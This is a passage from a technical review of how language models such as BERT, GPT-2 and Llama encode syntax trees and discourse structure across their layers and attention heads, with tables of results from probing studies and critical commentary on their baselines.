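| BERT-Base | Encoder | 12 | 8 | 0.815 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | Encoder | 12 | 9 | 0.788 |
| GPT-J-6B | Decoder | 28 | 8 | 0.783 |
| GPT-2 Small | Decoder | 12 | 8 | 0.776 |
| ModernBERT-base | Encoder | 22 | 15 | 0.762 |

In BERT, GPT-2 and ModernBERT, the peak comes after the attention part of the layer and before its feed-forward part. Four of the models peak between two thirds and three quarters of the way up, but GPT-J peaks at 29% of its depth. GPT-J has about 6 billion parameters but scores lower than BERT-Base, so size alone does not produce better trees. Vigneaux and colleagues trained only one probe at each point, so differences of one or two percentage points are unreliable.

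A tree drawn at random over n words gets 2/n of the links right on average, so chance on this measure is only 10% for a 20-word sentence.

### Phrase trees

A constituency tree contains more structure than a dependency tree. Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, compared the two kinds of tree for the same Penn Treebank sentences. The constituency trees contained 97% of the word groups in the dependency trees, but the dependency trees contained only 54% of the groups in the constituency trees.

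Arps and colleagues rebuilt labelled constituency trees from small decisions about neighbouring words. For each pair, one linear classifier predicts the type of the smallest phrase that contains both words. A second predicts how much deeper or shallower this phrase is than the one for the previous pair. A third predicts phrases that consist of a single word. In "United canceled the flight", the smallest phrase containing "United" and "canceled" is the sentence. For "canceled" and "the" it is the verb phrase, one level down, and for "the" and "flight" it is the noun phrase, another level down. "United" is a noun phrase by itself. Together, these predictions give the labelled tree (United (canceled (the flight))).

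The rebuilt trees reached an F1 of 82.6% with RoBERTa and 80.4% with BERT. The baseline, a BERT with the original trained input embeddings but random weights in every layer, reached 51.4%. This baseline is demanding because the embeddings already contain a good deal of information about each word's part of speech. The 29-point gap between BERT and the baseline therefore comes from the trained layers rather than the embeddings.

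These classifiers received vectors from several layers at once, so their scores don't show which layers encode the trees. To find out, Arps and colleagues tested one layer at a time on two simpler tasks. In one, a classifier predicted the smallest phrase containing any two words of a sentence. In the other, it predicted whether a word begins, continues or ends a phrase. Scores were lowest for the input embeddings, highest for the middle layers, and lower again towards the top. On the two-word task, layers 4 and 5 of RoBERTa and layers 6 to 8 of BERT did better than all layers combined.

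The rebuilt trees also differ from model to model. When Arps and colleagues trained the classifiers on RoBERTa twice, the two sets of trees matched each other with an F1 of 96.3%. The trees from RoBERTa and XLNet, another encoder-style model of similar size, matched with an F1 of only 81.8%, about as closely as each set matched the correct trees.

Attempts to avoid trained classifiers have been much less successful. One method hides words from BERT, measures how strongly each hidden word affects the vectors of the others, and splits the sentence where the effects are weakest. *Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT's Syntactic Competence* (Niu, Lu and colleagues, 2022) re-examined this method. On short newspaper sentences, its trees had an F1 of 58.0%, but a rule that always branches to the right, as in (a (b (c d))), got 56.7%. Random vectors in place of BERT's got 51.6%, so most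 of the score came from the splitting procedure and the shape of English trees.

Niu and colleagues also trained a larger network to write out entire trees from different combinations of inputs. Given the parts of speech and a numerical code for the shape of the tree, it got 5.3% of the labelled trees exactly right, and adding BERT's vectors lowered this to 4.7%. They conclude that BERT has important but incomplete syntactic information. However, the network produced a well-formed tree for at most 21% of the sentences, whatever its inputs, so its failures may be due more to the network than to BERT.

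### The order in which trees form

In *Derivational Probing*, Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) tested whether some parts of a syntax tree appear in earlier layers than others, which a layer profile for whole trees does not show. They combined the structural probe with the expected layer of Tenney and colleagues. For each layer, they mixed the hidden states from the embeddings up to that layer, trained a matrix B on the mixture and built a minimum spanning tree. They then scored links in the large structure and the small structures separately. The large structure consists of the main verb and its direct dependents, and the small structures are the phrases below them. In "The concert caused a major stir", the large structure is concert–caused and caused–stir. The small structures are The–concert in the subject, and a–stir and major–stir in the object.

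They used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia with automatically produced trees, and repeated the training with five random seeds. In both BERT-Base and BERT-Large, the large structure had a higher expected layer than the small ones in all four sentence types. They interpret this as BERT building structure from the bottom up, first assembling phrases such as "a major stir" and later connecting them to the verb. In GPT-2 small and medium, the expected layers were close together, so both kinds of structure seem to emerge in parallel.

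Word distance could partly explain the order in BERT. In the example, the two large-structure links span one and three words, and the three small-structure links span one, two and one. Slobodkin and colleagues had already shown that dependencies get a higher expected layer when they span more words, and Vigneaux and colleagues found that deeper layers of BERT are better at recovering long links. Comparing large and small structures with links of equal length would separate the effect of distance from that of structure size, but Someya and colleagues did not do this.

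Someya and colleagues also looked for a link between the layers at which structure forms and errors in subject-verb agreement, using 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid/avoids spicy dishes". BERT-Base preferred the correct verb in 984 pairs and BERT-Large in 983. In the failed cases, the large structure tended to form too early in BERT-Base and too late in BERT-Large. They suggest that there is an optimal range of layers for forming it. This is a hypothesis at best, because there were only 16 and 17 failures and the two models showed opposite patterns. The test does not address whether models with better tree scores are also better at grammar.

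### Word distance and depth

Most syntactic links in English are short, so a probe could score well by linking nearby words. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) examined which links probes get wrong. They trained structural probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-Large, along with polar probes, an extension that also predicts each link's type and direction. They tested both probes on web texts and on 80,000 artificial sentences that varied one factor at a time.

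Accuracy fell as links spanned more words and as they sat deeper in the tree. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", having three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Surprisal, a measure of how unpredictable a word is given the words before it, made little difference. The three factors tend to occur together in real text, so Diego-Simón and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the probe's errors from all three. Distance and depth again mattered most.

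The probe made errors even on "The mouse by the cat moves". It often linked "moves" to both "mouse" and "cat", and because a tree has a fixed number of links, it then missed the link between "by" and "cat". The subject-verb link was harder to recover when both nouns were singular or both plural, and errors increased when the verb had the wrong form. This confusion was milder in BERT-Large than in the two decoders.

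Diego-Simón and colleagues compared trained probes with two baselines. One built minimum spanning trees from the raw hidden states, without a matrix B, and the other used only the positions of the words, plus a little noise. The probes were far more accurate than either, so closeness in the sentence cannot explain all of their success. But their advantage over raw distances disappeared for very deep links, about ten levels below the root, and for the innermost subject and verb of nested sentences such as "The cat that the fox chases moves", where "fox" and "chases" are neighbours. The raw baseline shows how much B adds, but not whether the information came from the language model's training. An untrained model is a better comparison for that.

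Scores also differ greatly between types of link. Vigneaux and colleagues found the highest scores for fixed expressions such as "as well as" and for passive auxiliaries, as in "was eaten". Links between a main verb and the verb of an adverbial clause, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them", scored among the lowest. Passive auxiliaries and adverbial clauses are about equally common in the corpus, so frequency does not explain the difference.

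Three properties of a link type together explained 74% of the variation across 42 types in BERT-Base, and 61% to 75% in the other four models. The first is the average logarithm of the distance between the linked words. Its coefficient of −0.252 means that doubling the distance goes with a score about 17 percentage points lower, if the other two properties stay the same. The second is the spread of the distances. The third is the diversity of the words that others depend on, which Vigneaux and colleagues measured with a modified entropy:

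H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y)

Here p(x) is the share of links of this type in which x is the word depended on, and Z(x, y) is the similarity of words x and y, from 0 to 1. For two equally frequent words with a similarity of 0, H is 1. If their similarity is 0.8, H is −log₂(0.5 + 0.4), or about 0.15. In BERT-Base, scores were about 8 points lower for each additional unit of H. A probe that responded only to the grammatical relation would score the same however varied the words were, so this is evidence that the probe depends partly on the particular words.

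However, accuracy hardly changed with distance for clauses that serve as objects, such as "he needs cookies" in "I think he needs cookies", even though these links span the widest range of distances.

Vigneaux and colleagues also probed a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with their words in random order. Its best attachment score was 0.093, and the effect of distance vanished. They take this as proof that the distance effect does not come from the scoring method or the treebank. The evidence is weaker than that, because 0.093 is roughly what random trees would get, and a probe that performs at chance cannot get worse with distance. Linking neighbouring words would score much higher, so the probe apparently failed to recover even word order from this model.

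### Word meaning and nonsense sentences

A probe can also guess links from what words mean. For example, a chef is more likely than a store to run out of something, so a probe with access to word meanings could link "chef" to "was" in "the chef who ran to the store was out of food". Researchers remove such clues by using sentences that are grammatical but make no sense.

In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained two kinds of probe on the hidden states of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa for normal text. They then tested the probes on sentences with invented words, which they call Jabberwocky sentences after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. Every combination of probe and model did worse on these than on normal sentences. For one of the probes, the attachment score fell by 15.4 points on average. They conclude that tree probes do not isolate syntax, because meaning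 in the training data helps the probes.

The drop may overstate the role of meaning. A language model has never seen an invented word in training, so it lacks the word's grammatical habits as well as its meaning. For this reason Arps and colleagues used real words. They replaced a third or two thirds of the words in the Penn Treebank with others that occur elsewhere with the same part of speech and the same types of links. One result begins "Mr. Vinken is growth without Elsevier Hills". These are the F1 scores for entire constituency trees, in per cent:

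| Words replaced in training | Words replaced in test | RoBERTa | BERT | Randomised BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 82.6 | 80.4 | 51.4 |
| One third | One third | 77.8 | 74.0 | 46.1 |
| Two thirds | None | 78.3 | 74.6 | 48.0 |
| Two thirds | Two thirds | 72.8 | 69.6 | 44.7 |

When two thirds of the words are replaced in both training and test, BERT loses about 11 points and the randomised copy loses almost 7, so BERT's advantage shrinks only from 29 to 25 points. Most of what the trained layers contribute therefore remains when the sentences stop making sense. Some of the remaining loss is probably due to bad grammar, since the replacements produced phrases like "did rejected". However, a third of the original words are still there, so the test does not remove meaning completely.

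Arps and colleagues also ranked individual entries of the hidden states by their importance to the classifiers that locate phrase boundaries. Of the top 10% for normal sentences, only 20.7% were also in the top 10% for the most altered ones. They suggest that different entries encode syntax and meaning. But they also found that almost any 20% to 30% of the entries, even randomly chosen ones, were enough for full accuracy. Because the entries are so redundant, two classifiers could rely on different ones and still use the same kind of information.

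Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, tested both objections together in 13 decoders with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained structural probes on ordinary text and applied them to 1,000 sets of three questions:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In "he ate", "him eat" and "him to eat", the pronoun is the subject of the second verb in the sentence, one link away in the dependency tree. Yet the probe's distance between them was smaller for "he ate" than for "him eat", and larger for "him to eat". This held at a majority of layers in all 13 models. The differences were modest, roughly 0.1 to 0.3, compared with typical probe distances of 2 to 3.

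Word distance cannot explain the first shift, because the pronoun and the verb are adjacent in both "him eat" and "he ate". But the two questions have different main verbs, so Chen and Chin also compared "What did she expect he ate?" with "What did she expect him to eat?". The probe's distance was again larger in the second. The main verb's meaning cannot explain this difference, but word distance could, since "to" stands between "him" and "eat". The grammatical forms also differ, and the probe saw many typical subject-verb pairs like "he ate" in training, which alone might make their distance smaller.

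In a further experiment, Chen and Chin kept the words the same but replaced the main verb's hidden state at an early layer with that of a verb that takes the other type of clause, for example replacing the hidden state of "expect" with that of "think". In 10 of the 13 models, the distance between the pronoun and the second verb then moved in the expected direction for swaps both ways. Swaps between verbs that take the same type of clause had no consistent effect. In these models, the probe's distances evidently reflect the type of clause as well as the words and their positions. In Qwen3-4B, one of the swaps had the opposite effect, and Chen and Chin suspect that this model's distances depend more on surface features such as length.

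## Discourse structure across layers

Discourse structure connects clauses and sentences, for example when one gives the reason for another, whereas a syntax tree covers a single sentence. Researchers have probed language models for discourse structure since about 2020. The scores often vary less across layers than scores for syntax do, and their pattern across layers differs more between models. Simple cues such as text length may explain part of the scores.

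### Units, relations and trees

The passage "United canceled the flight because a storm had closed the airport, but the trains ran normally" has three *elementary discourse units*, the clause-like pieces from which discourse analysis starts:

1. United canceled the flight
2. because a storm had closed the airport,
3. but the trains ran normally.

Rhetorical structure theory (RST), which the linguists William Mann and Sandra Thompson developed in the 1980s, joins such units into a tree that covers the whole text. Unit 2 gives the cause of unit 1. Unit 1 is more central to the writer's purpose, so it is the *nucleus* of this relation and unit 2 is the *satellite*. Units 1 and 2 together contrast with unit 3. Both sides of a contrast have equal weight, so both are nuclei. The tree is ((1 2) 3). In the corresponding dependency tree, units 2 and 3 both depend on unit 1. The Penn Discourse Treebank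 uses a different framework that labels individual relations and the connectives that signal them, such as "because", without building a tree.

Each part of this analysis can serve as a probing task. A probe can be trained to find the boundaries before "because" and "but", identify which unit is the nucleus, classify the relation, or predict a missing connective. Other tasks, such as putting shuffled sentences back in order, need no annotation.

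### Rhetorical features in six models

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the rhetorical capacities of neural language models*, made an early attempt to locate discourse structure in the layers. They ran an automatic RST parser on 40,833 film reviews and reduced each tree to 24 numbers. Eighteen count how often each relation occurs, four describe the depth and branching of the tree, and two give the mean and variance of unit length. For the example passage, the relation counts would be one for cause, one for contrast and zero for the other sixteen, and the mean unit length would be 5.3 words.

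Their probe has to turn a review of any length into an input of fixed size. If X contains the hidden states of all the tokens, one per row, and W is a learned matrix that reduces each hidden state to 10 numbers, the probe computes

A = (XW)ᵀ(XW)

The matrix A always has 10 × 10 entries, and a linear map predicts the 24 features from them. The score is the mean squared error after every feature is scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. Zhu and colleagues report an error of 1,101.5 for this baseline, but they apparently computed it on the unscaled features.

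In BERT, multilingual BERT and RoBERTa, the error was similar at most layers and somewhat higher at the first and last. Zhu and colleagues contrast this with the middle-layer peaks that others had found for syntax. In GPT-2 and XLNet, the lower layers were slightly better for relation counts and unit lengths, and layers 2 to 6 were slightly better for tree shape. Results for the sixth model, XLM, were noisy.

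The baselines suggest that text length may flatten the profiles. GloVe and FastText, two sets of word vectors that ignore context, gave errors of 0.720 and 0.699, and a random vector for each word gave 0.724. Random vectors contain nothing about meaning, yet they removed more than a quarter of the error, probably because of text length. The entries of A are sums over all tokens, so they tend to grow with the length of the review, and longer reviews contain more relations and larger trees. Length is available at every layer, which by itself would flatten a profile. Most layers of the three BERT-type models did better than the word vectors, so length does not explain all of their performance. Some layers of GPT-2, XLM and XLNet did worse than random vectors, which shows only that this probe failed to extract any discourse information from those layers.

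### Seven tasks, seven models and four languages

*Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models* (Koto, Lau and Baldwin, 2021) tested a wider range of abilities by training small MLP probes on each of the 12 layers of seven frozen models. For BART and T5, which have both an encoder and a decoder, layers 1 to 6 are the encoder and layers 7 to 12 are the decoder.

The table gives the best English scores for four of the models, with the layers that produced them in parentheses. Scores are accuracies, except for sentence order (a rank correlation, where random orders average 0) and unit boundaries (F1). The guessing column gives chance for the two tasks with a fixed number of options. For connectives, nuclei and relations, it gives the accuracy of always choosing the most frequent label, calculated from the published label counts.

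| Task | Guessing | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next sentence, from four | 0.25 | 0.99 (12) | 0.96 (5–7) | 0.93 (6–7) | 0.97 (5) |
| Order of 3 to 7 sentences | 0 | 0.35 (6) | 0.39 (7) | 0.34 (8) | 0.41 (6) |
| Connective, from 15 | 0.20 | 0.59 (9, 11) | 0.54 (8–10) | 0.52 (6–7) | 0.54 (8–10) |
| Nucleus or satellite | 0.59 | 0.81 (8) | 0.79 (5, 6, 9) | 0.77 (6, 8) | 0.80 (6, 10) |
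| Relation, from 18 | 0.37 | 0.65 (7–9) | 0.61 (6–10) | 0.60 (7) | 0.62 (5, 6, 9, 10) |
| Unit boundaries | – | 0.56 (6–7) | 0.92 (2) | 0.42 (6, 7, 11) | 0.89 (3) |
| Story ending, from two | 0.50 | 0.76 (11) | 0.85 (11) | 0.77 (7–10) | 0.82 (12) |

Choosing the next sentence was easy for most models, but predicting sentence order was hard for all of them. Koto and colleagues rank RoBERTa and BART's encoder highest on average across the tasks. This ranking depends heavily on the task of finding discourse unit boundaries, since BERT's best layers beat both models on connectives, nuclei and relations. The gap between BART's encoder and decoder also comes almost entirely from the boundary task, where F1 ranges from 0.62 to 0.89 in the encoder and from 0.10 to 0.47 in the decoder. On the other six tasks, the best decoder layer is within 0.03 of the best encoder layer.

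The best layers differ widely between models. BERT does best in layers 7 to 10 and ELECTRA in its last three. ALBERT's accuracy on relations jumps from 0.52 at layer 11 to 0.63 at layer 12, whereas RoBERTa's rises only from 0.55 at layer 1 to 0.61 at layer 6.

Part of this variety probably comes from the input to the probes. For most tasks, Koto and colleagues used the hidden state of the start marker in BERT and ALBERT, but averaged the hidden states of all tokens in the other models. At layer 1, the two models probed through the start marker score 0.38 and 0.40 on relations, barely above guessing, while the five probed through averages score 0.50 to 0.55. Information from the text has had only one layer to reach the start marker by then, whereas an average includes every word from the beginning. The steep rise in BERT may therefore reflect how information reaches the marker rather than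 where BERT computes discourse relations.

Koto and colleagues used separate BERT models for Chinese, German and Spanish, and concluded that the best layers for a task are consistent across languages. The label counts make this less convincing. In Chinese, layers 1 to 4 score 0.53 on nuclei and 0.36 on connectives, the same as always choosing the most frequent label. In German, 43% of the connectives in the test set are labelled with the catch-all class "other", and no layer scores above 0.45. The German connective task, which had only 900 training examples, therefore provides almost no evidence of discourse information at any layer.

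### Discourse trees from attention matrices

Another approach builds trees directly from attention, without training a probe. *Predicting Discourse Trees from Transformer-based Neural Summarizers* (Xiao, Huber and Carenini, 2021) assumes that units with high mutual attention belong close together in the tree. Its algorithm for constituency trees compares every way of splitting a text in two and adds up the average attention across each split.

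Suppose the mutual attention in the example passage is 0.30 between units 1 and 2, 0.10 between 2 and 3, and 0.20 between 1 and 3. The tree ((1 2) 3) scores 0.30 for joining 1 and 2, plus 0.15 for the average attention between that pair and unit 3, for a total of 0.45. The tree (1 (2 3)) scores 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35, so the algorithm chooses the first tree, which is correct. This calculation leaves out a term for the importance of single units.

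Xiao and colleagues applied the method to models they had trained to summarise news. On GUM, a collection of English texts from several genres, dependency trees from one head reached an attachment score of 34.5%, compared with 0.9% for trees from random matrices. The head was better at short links. On newspaper articles, 78% of the links it got right joined neighbouring units, although such links make up 53% of the links in the correct trees.

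In *Towards Understanding Large-Scale Discourse Structures in Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Huber and Carenini (2022) extended the method to BERT and BART. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and many articles are longer, so they moved a 512-token window through the text one token at a time. For each head, they added up the overlapping attention matrices and divided each cell by the number of windows that covered it. They then averaged the attention between the tokens of each pair of units, in both directions, and built a tree from the resulting matrix.

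They compared the trees with several baselines. The right-branching tree for the example is (1 (2 3)), and the left-branching one is ((1 2) 3). In a chain, each unit depends on the one before it, so the chain would get the link from 2 to 1 right and wrongly attach 3 to 2. Huber and Carenini also tested randomly initialised models and a parser trained on annotated trees. The table gives scores in per cent for the best head of each model:

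| | News: phrases | News: links | GUM: phrases | GUM: links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 35.7 | 45.3 | 33.0 | 45.2 |
| BERT, random weights | 25.5 | 13.3 | 23.2 | 12.4 |
| BART | 39.1 | 41.7 | 31.8 | 41.8 |
| BART, random weights | 25.3 | 12.5 | 23.2 | 12.2 |
| BART, fine-tuned on CNN-DM news summaries | 40.9 | 44.3 | 32.7 | 42.8 |
| Right-branching tree or chain | 9.3 | 40.4 | 9.4 | 41.7 |
| Parser trained on the same collection | 72.0 | 71.2 | 58.6 | 56.7 |

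The evidence is better for constituency trees than for dependency trees. On phrases, BERT scores about 10 points above the same model with random weights. Its lead over the right-branching tree is much larger, but even random weights beat that baseline easily. On dependency links, the chain is the harder baseline to beat, and on GUM it scores only 0.1 points below BART. The dependency trees from both models also resembled chains more than they resembled the correct trees, so much of their score may come from linking neighbours.

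Huber and Carenini report results only for the best of BERT's 144 heads and the best of the 192 in BART's encoder, which they identified using the correct trees. Such a head is hard to find in advance. In *Discourse Structure Extraction from Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models in Dialogues*, Li, Huber and colleagues (2023) found the best head in the same deep position in three models, but only by checking every head. Their automatic selection method chose other heads, which were within the top 10%.

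Heads that produced good constituency trees were mostly in the higher layers, while those for dependency trees were spread across all layers. Fine-tuning changed the scores little. Training BERT to classify sentiment, or to judge whether one sentence follows from another, lowered its scores by at most 3.5 points. Training BART to summarise news articles from the CNN-DM collection raised all four scores, by 0.9 to 2.6 points. Training it on XSUM, a news collection with shorter summaries, raised three scores by at most 1 point and lowered the one for links on GUM by 1.9 points. Training it to answer questions raised scores on news but lowered them on GUM. The same heads tended to produce similar trees before and after fine-tuning, so the patterns seem to come mostly from the original training.

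### Attention scores in newer decoders

In *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in 23 decoders and 13 languages. They mapped the labels of four discourse frameworks to 17 shared labels, such as causal, adversative and elaboration, because discourse datasets use different names for similar relations. Their data contain about 224,000 relations, more than half of them in English.

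Their probes use attention scores instead of hidden states. For two text spans, they take three numbers from every head: the highest attention score within the first span, the highest within the second, and the highest from a token in the second span to one in the first. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which gives 3,072 numbers. An MLP then predicts the relation. For comparison, Eichin and colleagues trained DisCoDisCo, a system that had won a 2021 competition in classifying discourse relations. They trained one version on all the data, with XLM-R as its encoder, and a separate version for each dataset, with encoders that varied between datasets. These are average accuracies over the datasets:

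| Model or system | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| DisCoDisCo, trained separately on each dataset | 65.7 |
| Aya-23-35B | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.1 |
| Phi-4 (14.7 billion parameters) | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.1 |
| DisCoDisCo, trained on all the data together | 47.9 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 43.8 |

Larger models generally scored higher, but Aya-23-35B, which had extensive multilingual training, beat models twice its size. The probes on larger models beat the reference system when both used all the data, but none reached the average of the separately trained versions, so attention scores lack much of what a trained system can extract from the text.

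Much of the accuracy does not require attention between the spans. For Phi-4, scores within the spans alone gave 41.3% accuracy, scores between them gave 46.9%, and all the scores together gave 51.9%. The scores within a span may reflect its length or the presence of a connective, and Eichin and colleagues did not run an untrained model to measure how much accuracy such cues could produce.

Eichin and colleagues examined single layers in Aya-23-35B. Accuracy rose quickly in the early layers and levelled off around layers 10 to 15. In later layers it fell by only 5 to 10% for Romance and Germanic languages, but by almost half for Turkish and Thai before rising again at the end. Adversative relations were easiest around layers 10 to 20, while explanations and evaluations were hard at every layer. Eichin and colleagues conclude that the middle layers represent discourse most similarly across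 languages, although for most European languages accuracy levels off there more than it peaks.

Discourse information can look more localised in small, controlled tests. *For What Reason?* (Bhattacharyya and Wein, 2026) probed every head of Llama-3-8B on sentences such as "John studied hard, yet he was unable to pass the exam". At the word "so" or "yet", probes on two heads in layer 3 predicted "able" or "unable" almost perfectly, and most of the other heads with accurate probes were in layers 8 to 16. At the last token, probes on heads in layers 13 and 14 were the most accurate. The paper also mentions heads in layers 6 and 7 with accuracies above 0.5, but guessing between two answers would give 0.5 on average. The study used only 130 training examples and 30 test examples, all built on one template.

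Intervention experiments also suggest a more definite location for discourse relations. *Discursive Circuits* (Miao and Kan, 2025) searched a fine-tuned GPT-2 medium for the connections that make it choose a continuation that fits "so" or "but". Some of the connections used for discourse relations were not shared with features such as negation and synonymy. Those connections were absent from the lower layers and ran mainly from layers 8–16 to layers 10–20 of the model's 24.

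### Why the profiles are flat

Discourse relations span more text than most syntactic links. As Slobodkin and colleagues found within sentences, longer examples tend to need more layers, so a dataset with mixed lengths blends early and late profiles into one flat curve. Computing a separate profile for each range of lengths would show whether mixed lengths cause the flatness.

Pooling, which combines many token vectors into one input, can also flatten or shift a profile, as the contrast between averages and start markers suggests. Researchers could separate its effect from the model's by applying the same pooling to the input embeddings and to an untrained model.

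Discourse labels are also much less reliable than syntactic ones. Zhu and colleagues cite figures showing that humans reproduce the annotated relations with 65.8% accuracy, while the best parsers of the time scored slightly over 60%. Their own labels came from a parser trained on newspaper articles, which made further mistakes on film reviews. If a third of the labels were effectively random, a real difference of 15 points between two layers would shrink to about 10. Scoring the probes only on examples where several annotators agree would reduce this problem. Researchers could also corrupt a third of the labels in a part-of-speech task and see whether its profile across layers becomes as flat as the one for discourse.

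Connectives let a probe succeed without analysis of the text. The input embedding of "because" already signals a causal relation, so a probe may do well at every layer. The Thai data of Eichin and colleagues contain only relations with explicit connectives, which are known to be easier to classify. A probe given only the connective would measure this advantage. Testing on relations without connectives would remove it, and Koto and colleagues removed it in their connective task by hiding the connective.

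Hiding connectives doesn't control for length, so length needs its own baseline. A classifier given only the number of tokens in each span, or in the whole document for features like those of Zhu and colleagues, would show how much of the score can be achieved from length alone.

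## Attention heads that follow syntactic relations

The discourse studies built trees from a head's entire attention matrix. Research on syntax has mostly used a simpler test, based only on the largest weight in each row. If a noun's largest weight usually goes to the verb whose object it is, researchers say the head follows the object relation. The test needs no probe, so a high score can't be due to anything a probe learned. But a head whose largest weight always goes to the next word will also match many syntactic links, because most of them are short. Much of the work since 2019 has tried to distinguish such heads from heads that respond to syntax.

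### Scoring a head by its most attended word

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, scored all 144 heads of BERT-Base in this way. The tokenizer split about 8% of their words into pieces, so they converted the weights between tokens into weights between words. They summed the attention to a split word's pieces and averaged the attention from them, which kept each word's outgoing attention at a total of 1. They ignored the special markers and treated the word that each word attended to most as the head's prediction, which they checked against the dependency trees of the Penn Treebank.

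In the invented matrix for "United canceled the flight", each of the three dependents has its largest weight on the word it depends on, so the attention head scores 3/3 in that direction. In the opposite direction, "canceled" has two dependents but only one largest weight, which is on "flight", so the head finds the object and misses the subject. Clark and colleagues scored both directions, and for nearly every relation they list, the best head attended from the dependent to the word it depends on.

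Clark and colleagues compared the best head for each relation with a baseline, the best rule for that relation that always picks the word at the same relative position. In the example, the rule "the next word" is right for "United" and "the" but wrong for "flight", so it scores 2/3. For objects alone, the best rule is "two words to the left", since English often has an article between a verb and its object.

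The method needs a small change for decoders because only the later word of a pair can attend to the earlier one. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reports that rescaling the weights of the two directions made little difference to the scores.

### The results of 2019

These are some of the accuracies that Clark and colleagues found, in per cent. The arrow in each example runs from the word whose row they examined to the word it should pick:

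| Relation | Example | Layer of best head | Best head | Best offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb particle | up → give | 6 | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Determiner | the → flight | 8 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Object of a verb | flight → canceled | 8 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Object of a preposition | through → Houston | 9 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Adjective | long → flight | 4 | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Noun before a noun | storm → warning | 4 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
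| Subject | United → canceled | 8 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Clause as object | left → said | 8 | 48.8 | 12.4 |
| All relations together | | 7 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The best head for objects is more than twice as accurate as the best fixed offset, so position alone clearly can't explain its accuracy. For a noun before another noun, the best head is no more accurate than always choosing the next word. Each figure is the highest among 144 heads and two directions, so a lead of 0.2 points would mean nothing even before correcting for the number of heads tested. No single head does well on syntax as a whole.

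The score also ignores the size of the largest weight. Once markers are left out, a word with a weight of 0.04 can count as the head's prediction just as much as one with 0.9. Small weights on words are likely in layers 6 to 10, where more than half of BERT's attention goes to the marker that separates texts. Clark and colleagues suspect that a head attends to this separator when its function does not apply. In the head for objects, for example, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. Even so, including the markers changed the accuracy of most heads very little.

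At about the same time, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, examined the encoders of translation models, each with 48 heads. Their best heads also did well on objects, with accuracies of up to 84%, against 46% for always choosing the most frequent position. For adjectives and adverbs, their lead over this baseline was much smaller. The results also depended on the training text. The best head for attending from verb to subject reached 45% in a model trained on standard translation data, against a baseline of 35%, and 77% in one trained on film subtitles, against a baseline of 45%. Voita and colleagues suggest that subtitles require more attention to subjects because "I" and "you" are much more common in them.

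Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, repeated the test on BERT-Large and the large version of RoBERTa, each with 384 heads. BERT's best head found 86.4% of objects and RoBERTa's found 69.3%, compared with 40.5% for the best offset. RoBERTa beat the offset by less than a percentage point on adjectives (79.3% against 78.7%) and adverbs (58.5% against 57.6%). A BERT with randomised weights was an easier baseline to beat, scoring far below the offsets.

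Htut and colleagues also used a spanning-tree algorithm to build a complete tree from each head's attention matrix. The best trees were only slightly better than a right-branching baseline, even though the algorithm had the correct root of each sentence and the baseline did not. They conclude that some BERT heads specialize in single relations but no head captures whole trees.

After fine-tuning on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, BERT's best reported score for clauses that act as subjects rose from 48.1% to 63.0%. This effect is weaker than it looks, because all the published scores for this relation are multiples of 1/27. There were probably only 27 such clauses, which would make the gain four clauses.

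A single head may score low on a relation because several heads each cover part of it. *Universal Dependencies according to BERT* (2020) reports that a head in layer 3 links adjectives to nouns up to two positions away, while a head in layer 7 links them over longer distances, as in "a stable, green economy". Averaging the two heads' attention matrices covers more of the relation than either head does alone.

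Clark and colleagues also trained a classifier on the attention weights of all 144 heads in BERT. It reached an attachment score of 61%, or 77% when it also used word vectors to choose which heads to rely on for each word. A classifier given the same word vectors and the distances between words, but no attention weights, reached 58%. BERT's attention weights therefore add a good deal of syntactic information to that in the word vectors and distances, although this result depends on a trained classifier.

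An attention weight that word position cannot explain may still not reflect syntax. *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* (2022) points out that two words can have a high weight because they refer to the same thing or have similar meanings. Clark and colleagues found that a head in layer 5 of BERT-Base linked 65% of expressions to an earlier expression for the same thing, compared with 52% for a rule that picks the nearest earlier expression with the same main word.

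### Different cut-offs for the same label

Counting a model's syntactic heads requires a cut-off, and the early studies used different ones. Clark and colleagues set no numerical threshold and looked for heads that clearly beat the fixed-offset baseline. Voita and colleagues called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time, and syntactic if its accuracy was at least 10% higher than that of a baseline that always picks the most frequent relative position.

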